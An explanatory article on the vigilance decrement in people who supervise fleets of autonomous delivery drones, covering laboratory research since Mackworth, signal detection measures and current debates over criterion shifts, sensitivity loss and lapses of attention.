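# Vigilance decrement in people who monitor fleets of autonomous aircraft

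## What a fleet supervisor watches for, and how missed events are measured

Vigilance means staying ready to detect and respond to rare, unpredictable signals. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection, or slowing of response, the longer a person monitors. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the laboratory in 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University in Canada, lists road safety, radiology, air-traffic control and civil defense among the fields where missed signals or slow responses matter.

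A fleet supervisor oversees several self-flying aircraft from the ground. The aircraft are reliable, so for much of a shift the supervisor only has to watch for events that need action. Whether a person can do this for hours depends a good deal on what they have to notice and how it appears.

### A delivery operation in Texas

Flytrex delivers food and groceries by drone in the suburbs of Dallas. In October 2026 MIT Technology Review profiled one of its remote pilots, Trevor Wischnewsky. According to a summary of the profile in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Wischnewsky works from an operations center, where he monitors up to 10 drones at once at the busiest times but does not pilot them. Flytrex requires a drone pilot's certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a weeks-long training course, so that the pilot is ready to take over a drone if necessary.

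Each flight is short and follows the same pattern. The FAA's *Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2024) for Causey Aviation Unmanned, Flytrex's operating partner, describes it. The drone climbs to 33 feet, hovers for system checks, and rises to 230 feet. It flies a planned route at about 33 miles per hour for one to eight minutes, descends to around 80 feet over the customer's address, lowers the package on a tether, climbs again and flies the same route home. The phases add up to a round trip of roughly 4 to 18 minutes. If ten drones are in the air and the average trip takes 11 minutes, one takes off and another lands about every 66 seconds. The supervisor's screen therefore always shows movement, nearly all of it normal.

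The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Flytrex and its *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Causey both require the control station to show, in real time, each drone's altitude, position, direction, ground speed, distance from the station, battery condition, satellite-navigation signal and control-link strength. That is eight readings per drone, or eighty for a fleet of ten. The station must also alert the pilot, by sound or on the screen, to degraded system performance, a drone leaving its permitted area, a lost control link, or an intruder.

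Neither waiver fits Wischnewsky's desk exactly. Each allows at most six drones per pilot and requires human observers to watch the surrounding airspace, and the Flytrex waiver applies only in areas closed to the public. Flytrex is moving its home deliveries away from that model. Its chief executive, Yariv Bash, told DroneDJ that approval to fly beyond visual line of sight lets the company monitor fleets from command centers instead of posting observers across delivery zones. The FAA grants such approvals operator by operator, but its proposed Part 108 rule would largely replace that practice. A ten-drone station presumably shows its operator at least as much information as the waivers require, since it has to make up for the missing observers.

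Software handles most of the other tasks. Flytrex's route planner picks each path and keeps it away from places where crowds gather. Over Dallas, Flytrex shares airspace with Wing, the drone-delivery business of Google's parent Alphabet, and the two companies exchange flight plans automatically. If two drones are headed for the same airspace, the system changes their routes before a conflict occurs (DroneDJ, 2026), and according to DroneLife, nobody at either company has to coordinate by hand. By Flytrex's count, nearly 10,000 flights a month overlapped with those of other operators (sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries*, 2026). If one of Causey's drones loses its control link, it automatically follows a predetermined route to regain it and, if that fails, a fixed procedure.

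The pilot is left mostly with handling the weather. Wischnewsky recalled a flight on which the wind picked up suddenly, seconds after takeoff, and he intervened to bring the drone back safely. The waivers also require the pilot to give way when an observer reports another aircraft, react to unforeseen failures, and stop operations when anyone's safety is in jeopardy. Wing divides the work in much the same way. In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, Mark Blanks describes pilots who watch missions, weather, other air traffic and the health of the whole system, and who respond to alerts. They have no live camera feed, so they can notice a problem with a drone only if it appears as a symbol on a map, a number or an alert.

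### Three tasks under one word

"Monitoring" can mean at least three things in this job, and they make different demands.

Spotting an unannounced anomaly means noticing a problem without an alert or other prompt. One drone's battery might be draining faster than the others' while still above the level that triggers an alert, or its ground speed might fall as a headwind strengthens. The supervisor does not know whether such a sign will appear during the shift, when it will appear, or on which drone.

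When a supervisor judges an alert, software has already picked out which drone to check and when. The supervisor still has to decide whether the warning is real and what to do about it.

Routine status checks are easier to prepare for because the supervisor knows when they will happen and what a good result looks like. For example, the supervisor checks the battery, the link and the local wind before a launch.

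Vigilance research directly covers spotting unannounced anomalies, which is what participants in its experiments have to do. It applies only partly to alerts. Someone who has waited two hours may miss a silent on-screen alert or respond to it slowly, but whether that person believes the alert is a question for research on trust and decision making. Vigilance research also applies to routine checks when they are so frequent, and so rarely reveal a fault, that they become a stream of near-identical items, as in many laboratory tasks.

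The boundaries between these categories depend on the design of the software. Wischnewsky's gust counts as an unannounced anomaly if he saw the drone drift, and as an alert if the system flagged the wind first. Each new type of alert removes a kind of event from the vigilance task. The remaining events will tend to be ones the designers did not foresee or could not define precisely enough to automate, and supervisors have had little practice with those either.

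### Terms for a watch

Suppose a supervisor looks at each of ten drones once a minute for two hours, for a total of 1,200 looks. On six of those looks, someone paying full attention would see an anomaly. The standard terms apply to this example as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Fleet example |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | How long a person has been monitoring without a break | 50 minutes since the last break, even if the shift began three hours ago |
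| Event rate | How many items per minute the person must inspect, whether or not they are signals | 10 drone readouts a minute |
| Signal probability (prevalence) | The share of inspected events that are signals | 6 looks in 1,200, or 0.5% |
| Hit | A response to a real signal | The supervisor reports a drone as off its route, and it is |
| False alarm | A response when there was no signal | The supervisor recalls a drone for a failing battery, and the battery is fine |
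| Lapse | A period in which the person is not attending to the display and so responds to nothing | For 40 seconds the supervisor's thoughts are elsewhere, and no drone on the screen would get a response |
| Vigilance decrement | The fall in detection, or the slowing of response, as time on task increases | Over many watches, the supervisor catches 9 in 10 stray drones in the first half hour and 7 in 10 in the last |

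Sleep researchers use "lapse" in a second sense, which causes confusion. In the psychomotor vigilance task, a short reaction-time test, a lapse is conventionally any response that takes 500 milliseconds or more, so a person can lapse while looking straight at the display.

Slower responses belong in the definition of the decrement because they seem to accompany missed events. *The vigilance decrement* cites a 1966 survey by Buck, who concluded from the early experiments that lengthening reaction times and falling detection rates are signs of the same psychological change. In a fleet, a late response can also have the same effect as a miss. If a gust hits a drone that has just taken off, a supervisor who notices it half a minute late may no longer be able to do anything useful.

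Three other problems produce similar failures and are easy to mistake for the decrement. Sleepiness comes from lost sleep or the hour of the day and can impair a supervisor from the first minute, whereas the decrement grows during the watch and also affects rested people. Supervisors who trust automation too much believe the software will catch any problem, so they look less often, even early in a watch. In a slow takeover, the supervisor notices the fault but loses time working out what the drone is doing and how to intervene. A supervisor can have all of these problems at once, so a single missed anomaly at the end of a night shift is weak evidence for any one of them.

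### From hits and false alarms to d′ and c

The hit rate, the share of signals that a supervisor reports, is a poor measure of vigilance by itself, because a supervisor who reported every drone as faulty would score 100%. J. Mackworth and Taylor made this criticism of vigilance experiments in 1963. Vigilance researchers addressed the problem in the early 1960s by adopting signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets had put forward in 1954.

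The theory treats each look as producing an impression of how abnormal the drone seems. Impressions vary from look to look, even when nothing about the drone has changed. Those from normal drones form one bell curve, and those from faulty drones form another, of the same width but centered further toward "abnormal". The two curves overlap. The observer sets a threshold and reports a fault whenever the impression exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between them. (Many older papers give the criterion as beta, a different scale for the same idea.) Both follow from two observed rates:

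d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of non-signals that the person wrongly reports as signals. The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on the standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1.

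Take a supervisor with 90% hits and 5% false alarms. From a table or a spreadsheet, z(90%) = 1.28 and z(5%) = −1.64. Then

d′ = 1.28 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.93, and c = −½ (1.28 − 1.64) ≈ 0.18,

with the last digits coming from unrounded values. The picture of the two curves shows why this works. Only 5% of normal drones produce an impression above the threshold, so the threshold must sit 1.64 standard deviations above the center of the normal curve. Of the faulty drones, 90% exceed it, so it must sit 1.28 below the center of the faulty curve. The centers are therefore 2.93 apart. The midpoint lies 1.46 above the normal center, and the threshold is 0.18 beyond that. A positive c means that the supervisor is somewhat strict and wants a little more evidence than a neutral observer would before reporting a fault.

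A second supervisor with the same 90% hit rate but a 20% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of −0.22. This person is worse than the first at telling faulty drones from normal ones but makes up for it by reporting more readily, a difference the hit rate alone would not show. Researchers apply the same arithmetic to the early and late parts of a watch to try to work out whether a falling hit rate reflects weaker perception, a stricter criterion or lapses of attention.

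These measures were designed for laboratory experiments and are harder to apply to fleets. A 5% false-alarm rate in the two-hour watch above would mean about 60 false reports, one every two minutes, which no operator would tolerate. Real rates are presumably far lower, which makes d′ hard to estimate. Because z(0%) is minus infinity, d′ can't be calculated for a supervisor who never raises a false alarm unless the analyst applies a correction. In 1970 Swets and Kristofferson advised experimenters to aim for false-alarm rates above about 2% to get more reliable estimates. The hit rate is also imprecise when signals are rare. With six anomalies in a watch, each miss lowers it by about 17 percentage points.

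A laboratory task presents separate items, so the number of non-signals is known, but on a live map that number depends on an assumption, such as the "once a minute" in the example. If the supervisor raised 12 false alarms, the false-alarm rate would be 1% with 1,200 looks and 2% with 600, and d′ would differ by almost 0.3 even though the supervisor had done nothing differently. Misses are even harder to count in a working control room. If a drone strays and corrects itself unnoticed, the miss affects the hit rate only if someone later finds it in the flight logs.

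## Laboratory watch-keeping experiments since 1948

### From submarine patrols to the clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that marked German submarines. National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that they missed more and more blips as a watch went on, even though they were thoroughly trained and had every reason to try hard. Radar operators worked 8-hour shifts, and according to Noyes, Norman Mackworth had noticed that they began missing many targets after a fairly short time. The Royal Air Force needed to know how long a radar watch should last, so it asked Mackworth to study the problem.

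Mackworth simplified the radar watch. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a 6-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one step each second. Occasionally it skipped a position, and the participant had to report it. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* puts it at about 12 per half hour. At the half-hour rate, 12 of every 1,800 movements were signals, or 0.67%. Anomalies in the fleet example are about as rare, at six in 1,200 looks, but the clock produced 60 events a minute and the fleet only ten.

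Some participants watched the clock for two hours without a pause. Their detection accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour, then more gradually over the rest of the session. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully.

In one version of the test, Mackworth added a second board showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. He told participants to be on high alert from then on and to expect more signals. They did no better than people without the board, so it seems unlikely that the decline came simply from people forgetting that the task mattered.

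### How large the decline is and how soon it comes

Declines in detection at several laboratories are stronger evidence of a general human limit than results from a single clock test. In 1963, the psychologists Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett plotted performance curves from three laboratories on one graph, which *The vigilance decrement* redraws. All three tasks had about 30 signals an hour, and the observer knew exactly where each signal would appear. In one laboratory, detection fell from about 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it started at roughly 67% and 72% and fell to just above 50% after 120 and 80 minutes, respectively.

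The laboratories clearly differed in how hard their signals were to see, but detection declined in each. Even the mildest of the three declines, from 85% to 75%, increased missed signals by two thirds, from 15 in every hundred to 25.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, complained that the decline was "more presumed than established" and tried to plot 37 studies from 1950 to 1971 on common axes. Plotting every result against time on watch showed almost no pattern. A pattern appeared only after Teichner grouped the studies by how well people detected the signal at the start. Detection fell by about 10 percentage points on average, with half of that loss within 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35.

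These figures are the best short summary of the early work, but they rest on some rough choices. Few studies had measured how detectable the signal was before the watch began, so Teichner used the highest score from the first 30 minutes as the starting level. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so this choice probably exaggerates the loss a little. Teichner also drew the curves by eye. The loss varied widely between studies and was less than 10 points in about half of them.

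The type of signal explained some of the variation in losses. Losses were larger when people had to follow a moving pointer, shift their gaze between positions, or judge flashing lights, and Teichner attributed the extra loss to tired eyes. The largest losses occurred with a clock hand that moved continuously and occasionally paused. In one set of experiments, where the hand went round once a second, detection fell a great deal over the watch when the pauses were very short, but much less when they lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds. This matters for fleets because a drone that has left its route usually stays off it for much longer than a second.

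### Event rate

By the mid-1960s researchers had conflicting evidence on whether observers become worse at telling signals from non-signals during a watch, which would lower d′. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell when observers watched the pausing clock hand. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found only a stricter criterion in their own tasks, with no fall in d′. In 1965 Mackworth tested one possible reason for the difference by having observers watch a series of flashes for an occasional brighter one. Their d′ fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but held steady when they came slowly.

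If an experimenter doubles the number of flashes but keeps the number of signals per hour fixed, each flash becomes half as likely to be a signal, so an apparent effect of event rate could reflect the rarity of signals instead. To separate the two, several groups raised the number of signals in proportion to the number of events. Performance still worsened at the higher event rate, and the National Academies Press chapter reports that some investigators came to regard event rate as the most powerful stimulus factor in vigilance.

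The regularity of events matters as well as their rate. If an event comes exactly every two seconds, the observer can rest between events. Mark Scerbo and colleagues made the intervals irregular, so that people had to watch continuously, and performance fell. A delivery fleet is closer to the irregular schedule. Takeoffs and landings may average about one a minute, but orders arrive at irregular intervals.

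### Parasuraman's experiments

Event rate alone did not fully explain the differences between studies. Raja Parasuraman and Roy Davies proposed in 1977 that memory also mattered. In a simultaneous discrimination, everything the observer needs to recognize a signal is present at once, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In a successive discrimination, the observer has to compare the current event with a standard held in memory, as when both lights are dimmer than they were a moment ago.

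Parasuraman tested the idea in 1979, first with sounds. In the simultaneous task, participants heard short bursts of noise and listened for any that contained a 1,000-hertz tone. In the successive task, every event was a 1,000-hertz tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one. Each task ran at either 15 or 30 events a minute, which gave four groups. Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice at the fast rate, so roughly one event in 15 was a signal in every group. After practice, participants completed three 15-minute blocks. They rated every event on a four-step confidence scale, which let Parasuraman estimate d′ from more than yes-or-no answers.

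Hits and false alarms fell over the three blocks in all four groups, but d′ fell only in the group that did the successive task at 30 events a minute.

Hits can fall without a fall in d′, as the earlier fleet example shows. The supervisor starts with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 2.93. If hits drop to 80% and false alarms to 1.9%, d′ is unchanged but c rises from 0.18 to 0.62, which means the supervisor has become stricter. If hits drop to 80% and false alarms stay at 5%, d′ falls to 2.49. Three of Parasuraman's groups became stricter without losing sensitivity, while the fast successive group became stricter and also lost sensitivity.

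The two sound tasks differed in more than memory load, however. Only one involved picking a tone out of noise, and listening through noise may have protected sensitivity for some unrelated reason. Parasuraman's second experiment removed the noise by using pairs of flashing lights. In the successive version, the signal was a slight dimming of both lights. In one simultaneous version, only one light dimmed, and in the other, a small circle appeared in the middle of one light. Hits fell in all three versions, but d′ fell only when both lights dimmed. Since d′ held up when a single light dimmed, even without noise, memory looks like the better explanation.

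Parasuraman also sorted the published studies by sense, number of sources, discrimination type and event rate. Sensitivity declined only in successive tasks with a high event rate, which in practice meant at least 24 events a minute. Neither the number of sources nor whether people were listening or watching seemed to matter. Some successive tasks with a high event rate showed no loss, so the combination seemed necessary but not sufficient.

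### The 1995 meta-analysis

Judi See and colleagues revisited the question in 1995 with more data. They took 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, published between 1980 and 1992, that had tested adults and reported a measure of sensitivity. For each condition, they subtracted sensitivity in the last period of the watch from sensitivity in the first, then divided the difference by a measure of the statistical noise in the time effect, so a positive result means that sensitivity fell.

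The mean effect size was 0.73, a standardized figure that doesn't mean d′ fell by 0.73 or people missed 73% more signals. The median was only 0.55, partly because one extreme condition, at around 5, raised the mean. The great majority of conditions showed a loss of sensitivity, including many that would have counted as safe under Parasuraman's rule. See and colleagues concluded that such losses were much more common than earlier reviewers had thought.

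They also added a distinction. In their terms, a sensory task asks for a physical change, such as a brighter light or a louder tone, while a cognitive task uses letters, digits or other symbols. Event rate turned out to have different effects depending on the combination:

| Task | Predicted loss of sensitivity as events rise from 5 to 60 a minute |
|---|---|
| Successive, sensory | Rises from near zero to about 1.0 |
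| Simultaneous, cognitive | Rises from near zero to about 0.5 |
| Simultaneous, sensory | Falls modestly |
| Successive, cognitive | Falls modestly |

Parasuraman's experiments used sensory tasks, and the two analyses agree that among these, fast successive tasks produce the decrement. They disagree about symbolic tasks. In the meta-analysis, having all the information on the screen did not reduce the decrement when digits appeared in a fast stream. The reason is unclear, and this three-way interaction, drawn from 138 conditions in 42 studies, could partly reflect peculiarities of a few laboratories.

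The drop in hits during a watch is much better established than a loss of sensitivity, which researchers still dispute. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* found evidence that sensitivity falls, whereas Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, attributed the vigilance decrement in their task to a stricter criterion.

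### Four fleet displays

These schemes can sort the things a fleet supervisor looks at, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

A battery reading that falls too quickly is a successive, cognitive signal. The supervisor sees "61%" and has to remember what the figure was a minute ago, or know what it should be at this point in the flight. Parasuraman's rule predicts a loss of sensitivity only if readings come faster than about 24 a minute. The meta-analysis predicts a slightly larger loss at slow rates than at fast ones. If the display shows the expected charge beside the actual one, the task becomes simultaneous, and both the rule and the meta-analysis predict little or no loss if the supervisor checks ten times a minute.

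Detecting a route deviation is a simultaneous, sensory discrimination as long as the map shows the planned route, because the supervisor can see both the drone's symbol and the line. Parasuraman's rule predicts stable sensitivity for this kind of task at any event rate. The meta-analysis instead predicts a loss of sensitivity, which is again somewhat greater at slow rates. If the map leaves out the route, the supervisor has to remember it, and the discrimination becomes successive.

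A status light that dims slightly would closely resemble Parasuraman's successive task, so a supervisor's sensitivity could decline when many lights need checking each minute. A change from green to red is so easy to notice that a loss of sensitivity would hardly affect detection, and a supervisor who misses it was most likely not looking at the light.

Camera images fit the scheme worst. Wing's pilots have no live feed, but in a surveillance operation an operator might search video for a particular vehicle. This task is successive if the operator has to remember what the vehicle looks like, and simultaneous if a reference photograph is shown beside the video. But a vehicle is neither a simple change in brightness nor a symbol, and continuous video has no separate events to count. At most, the scheme suggests that searching fast-changing footage for a remembered target is risky.

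Parasuraman's rule therefore predicts no loss of sensitivity on any of the four displays at ten looks a minute. Hits should still fall, because supervisors become more reluctant to report a doubtful sign. But the sensitivity prediction depends on counting one look at one drone as one event. A supervisor who reads all eight required values for each of ten drones every minute inspects 80 items a minute, far above Parasuraman's threshold and beyond the range that See and colleagues plotted. Neither analysis explains how to choose between the two counts.

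Another difference from the laboratory probably favors the fleet supervisor. Most laboratory signals vanish almost at once, so an observer who looks away for a second misses them for good. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that when signals stay in view, detections don't decline over a watch. A low battery or a stray drone stays in view, so the supervisor will probably find it eventually, and a long watch may lead to late detections more than missed ones. But a late detection can still be harmful when a gust hits an aircraft just after takeoff.

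Experiments with several sources of signals are closer to monitoring a fleet, and their results conflict. Jerison had people monitor three displays and found that performance declined from the first signal. Jack Adams's group at the University of Illinois, whose work for the US Air Force appears in *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, used 6 to 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, though people missed many signals throughout. An FAA experiment on a simulated radar screen, *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, found no decline at its two lower traffic densities, but with 16 targets, detection slowed as the session went on, mainly because very late responses became more common. A supervisor's slowest responses may therefore reveal more than their average response time.

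### Limits of the laboratory evidence

Laboratory experiments present signals far more often than a supervisor of a well-run fleet is likely to see anomalies. Skips made up between 0.67% and 1% of the pointer's movements in Mackworth's clock test (sources differ), and about one event in 15 was a signal in Parasuraman's first experiment. In Parasuraman's slow condition, a participant saw about 45 signals in 45 minutes. A supervisor who sees three anomalies an hour would need 15 hours to see as many, and in a well-run fleet it might take months. Experimenters need frequent signals to calculate a hit rate, but this means their results are of very little use for predicting the performance of someone who has seen nothing wrong for days.

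A 45-minute experiment can capture the rapid early loss that Teichner described, but it cannot show whether a slower decline sets in during the fifth hour of a shift, whether the early loss returns in full after each break, or what happens over hundreds of shifts. Teichner noted that most studies gave people a brief practice period, with signals far more frequent than in the real test, and then tested them for only one or two sessions. Some of the early decline might come from people learning that signals are rarer than practice had led them to expect, which an experienced supervisor already knows.

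The volunteers, often students, also have little at stake. But the decrement affects professionals too. The field began with trained radar observers missing submarines, and in a 1989 study by Johnson and McMenemy, soldiers became slower to detect pop-up targets during three hours of simulated sentry duty. Training may help with some signals. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until detecting certain targets had become automatic, and found that performance on those targets then held steady through the watch. Fleet supervisors won't get several hundred trials from live flights if the aircraft are as reliable as they should be, so they would need a simulator to practice that much.

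## Why detection falls: weaker perception, stricter criterion or lapses of attention

A supervisor who catches fewer anomalies late in a watch may have become worse at telling faulty drones from normal ones, may want more evidence before reporting a fault, or may not be attending to the display. These causes need different remedies. A clearer display helps if the supervisor's perception has weakened. It helps less if the supervisor sees the fault but decides it is probably nothing, and less still if the supervisor's attention has lapsed.

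### One fall in hits, three causes

Suppose a supervisor starts a watch with 90% hits and 5% false alarms, as in the earlier example, and ends it with 75% hits. The change in false alarms depends on why hits fell. The table shows each case for a two-hour watch with 1,194 looks at normal drones.

| Situation | False-alarm rate | False reports in 1,194 normal looks | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
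| Start of the watch | 5% | 60 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Stricter criterion | 1.2% | 15 | 2.93 | 0.79 |
| Weaker sensitivity | 15% | 179 | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Lapses on one look in six | 4.2% | 50 | 2.41 | 0.53 |

If only the criterion changes, the threshold rises until just 75% of faulty drones exceed it. The threshold is then 0.67 standard deviations below the center of the faulty curve and about 2.25 above the center of the normal curve, so only 1.2% of normal drones exceed it.

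If sensitivity falls while c stays at 0.18, the curves move closer together and the threshold stays 0.18 above their midpoint. The threshold must again lie 0.67 below the faulty center, so the midpoint lies 0.86 below that center and d′ is twice that distance, or 1.71. The threshold is now only 1.04 above the normal center, so 15% of normal drones trigger a report.

Lapses, by contrast, do not change the supervisor's judgment. On five looks in six this person performs as before, and on the other responds to nothing. Both rates therefore fall by a sixth, hits from 90% to 75% and false alarms from 5% to 4.2%. An analyst who puts those rates into the standard formulas gets a d′ of 2.41 and a c of 0.53, and wrongly concludes that the supervisor has become both less sensitive and stricter.

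The 15% figure also depends on holding the criterion c fixed. If the supervisor keeps the threshold at the same point relative to normal drones, false alarms stay at 5% while hits fall to 75%, which gives a d′ of 2.32 and a c of 0.49. This real loss of sensitivity produces almost the same hit and false-alarm rates as the lapses do. Over a two-hour watch, the two cases would differ by about ten false reports.

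No formula can distinguish among weaker perception, a stricter criterion and lapses of attention using only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, because two numbers cannot determine four unknowns. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley list these unknowns in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*: sensitivity, criterion, the rate of lapses, and how often a person guesses "signal" during a lapse.

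### Too few false alarms

Even without considering lapses of attention, researchers need false alarms to distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion, and many vigilance experiments produce hardly any. Skinner and Giesbrecht criticize commonly used tasks for this in *Beyond detection rate*, and Thomson, Besner and Smilek made a broader critique based on the same problem in 2016. A person who adopts a stricter criterion should make fewer hits and fewer false alarms. If false alarms are already close to zero, only hits have room to fall, and the formula for d′ gives a lower value even though sensitivity has not changed.

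The error can be large. Suppose a person's true d′ is 4 throughout a watch, and a stricter criterion lowers their hit rate from 90% to 75%. Their true false-alarm rate drops from 0.33% to 0.04%. With 100 non-signals in each period, most people would raise no false alarms in either one. A common correction counts zero false alarms as half of one, which gives a rate of 0.5% both times. The calculated d′ then falls from 3.86 to 3.25, although the person's perception has not changed.

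Thomson and his co-authors tested the argument with a 12-minute online task. People watched a stream of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the remaining words named ordinary objects. For a second group, lures naming creatures without four legs replaced some of the objects and were as common as the targets. The lures drew many more false alarms. Sensitivity fell and the criterion became stricter in both groups when these measures were calculated from all the words. When they were calculated from only the targets and lures, sensitivity held steady, but the criterion still became stricter.

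Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that a shortage of false alarms distorts the criterion as well as d′, so it cannot count as evidence for one over the other. The example above supports this, since the true c rises by 0.61 but the calculated c rises by only 0.30. They also objected that the theory assumes two bell curves and lures add a third. An observer might then hold one threshold between objects and lures and another between lures and targets, and there are three separate sensitivities to measure. People also still had to read all the ordinary words that were dropped from the calculation, and according to Fraulini and colleagues' theory, that reading is what wears attention down.

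The critics also worried that participants had worked online and unsupervised, wherever they liked. Hancock, Szalma and colleagues, a group that included some of these critics, tested this in *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019). They gave the word task to 130 people in a laboratory and replicated the original results when they used nonparametric and corrected measures.

Nonparametric measures have problems too. A′ (read "A-prime") is a popular alternative to d′ that supposedly avoids assumptions about bell curves. *The vigilance decrement* describes simulations by McCarley and colleagues in which A′ fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral in either direction, even though true sensitivity stayed the same. A monitor who starts slightly strict and grows stricter will therefore appear to lose sensitivity on that measure.

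Thomson's arithmetic is right, and it weakens many reports that sensitivity falls in easy tasks, but it doesn't show that sensitivity never falls. Jane Mackworth and Taylor's pausing-clock experiments in the 1960s mostly produced many false alarms, yet d′ still fell. It fell even when observers had to choose between alternatives and so had no criterion to shift. Lapses of attention could explain that result, since someone who wasn't watching would have to guess.

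### Psychometric curves

Researchers can separate the causes by varying the strength of the signal. Imagine drones that stray from their routes by anything from 1 to 200 meters, and plot the share that a supervisor reports against the distance. The plot, called a psychometric curve, is usually S-shaped. A supervisor who becomes stricter needs a larger deviation before reporting, so the whole curve slides to the right. Weaker sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its top, because even a drone 200 meters off its route goes unreported when nobody is attending, and guesses raise its bottom. In symbols, adapted from Gyles and colleagues:

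P(report) = (1 − L) × Φ((x − k) / s) + L × g

Here x is the signal's strength, k is the threshold, and s is the amount of random error in the person's judgment. A larger s means lower sensitivity. L is the lapse rate, and g is the chance of reporting a signal during a lapse. The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the standard bell curve into a percentage.

The method needs far more data than one watch supplies. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2020) therefore pooled data from 99 people in a statistical model that estimates individuals and the group together. Participants judged for 20 minutes whether the gap between two dots exceeded a set size. From the first four minutes to the last four, their criterion became stricter, their lapses increased and their sensitivity fell. The published version, *Psychometric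 Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), was for a while the best evidence that sensitivity can really fall.

Román-Caballero and colleagues challenged it in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*. They fitted the same kind of curve to existing data from 553 people on a different task, in which the rare signal was an arrow displaced vertically from the arrows beside it. The criterion and the lapse rate changed, but sensitivity did not. They suggested that McCarley and Yamani's participants, who had to remember the standard gap, had partly forgotten it rather than become less able to see. That would fit Parasuraman's finding that sensitivity falls in fast tasks that load memory.

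Later studies have mostly gone against a loss of sensitivity, even with a remembered standard:

- In two online experiments with 102 and 192 people, Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, found a stricter criterion, more lapses and fewer "signal" guesses. The evidence on sensitivity was not strong either way.
- A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, attributed most of the decrement to the criterion and lapses.
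- The experiment in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* had 356 participants judging gaps embedded in moving visual noise, 40 times a minute, which the researchers chose because such demands should wear sensitivity down. They found decisive evidence against a loss. They also reanalyzed an earlier report of one and traced it to a badly specified model.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) concluded that studies following McCarley and Yamani's had found only two robust contributors to the decrement, a stricter criterion and lapses of attention. Several of those studies come from McCarley and Yamani's own collaboration, but Skinner and colleagues, working outside it, found supporting evidence in 2026 with a different method. Their participants judged every image in a stream as short (1.64 seconds) or long (2.04 seconds) and had to press a key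 each time, so the researchers could identify failures to respond. These failures became more common, but they did not cause the shift toward a stricter criterion.

Some recent evidence, however, suggests that perception does weaken. In an 18-minute experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, d′ fell among people who received no feedback, and the average drop was about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. But the researchers calculated d′ from hits and false alarms, so lapses of attention could have caused some of that drop.

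Curve fitting can also mistake other errors for lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* notes that if the strongest signals in an experiment are still fairly hard to see, errors on them may reflect poor sensitivity instead. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* shows that when people's starting point shifts with the outcomes of earlier trials, the top of the averaged curve can be lowered without any inattention. The evidence for a stricter criterion is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of any lapse rate.

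Lapses also seem to account for little of the decrement in these short tasks. In the task by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, 180 people played the part of cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit readings and had to judge whether they came from normal activity, which averaged 490, or malicious activity, which averaged 510. The task is more like reading battery levels than watching a flickering light. Over 12 minutes the estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, and the chance of guessing "malicious" during a lapse fell from 70% to 56%. For someone who catches 75% of signals while attentive, those changes would lower the hit rate by about one percentage point. Participants also became slightly more accurate at averaging the readings, and their overall hit rate barely changed.

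The results may be quite different on a real watch. Signals made up 20% of the events in that experiment, and a rise of two percentage points in the lapse rate over 12 busy minutes is little guide to how the rate would change over two quiet hours.

### Resource depletion

A stricter criterion or a higher lapse rate describes how a person's responses changed but doesn't explain why. The most widely cited explanation comes from Joel Warm, a psychologist at the University of Cincinnati, and his colleagues, who treat attention as a limited supply. Every decision about whether an event is a signal uses some of that supply, and a demanding task uses it faster than the person can replenish it. As the supply shrinks, the person gets worse at telling signals from other events.

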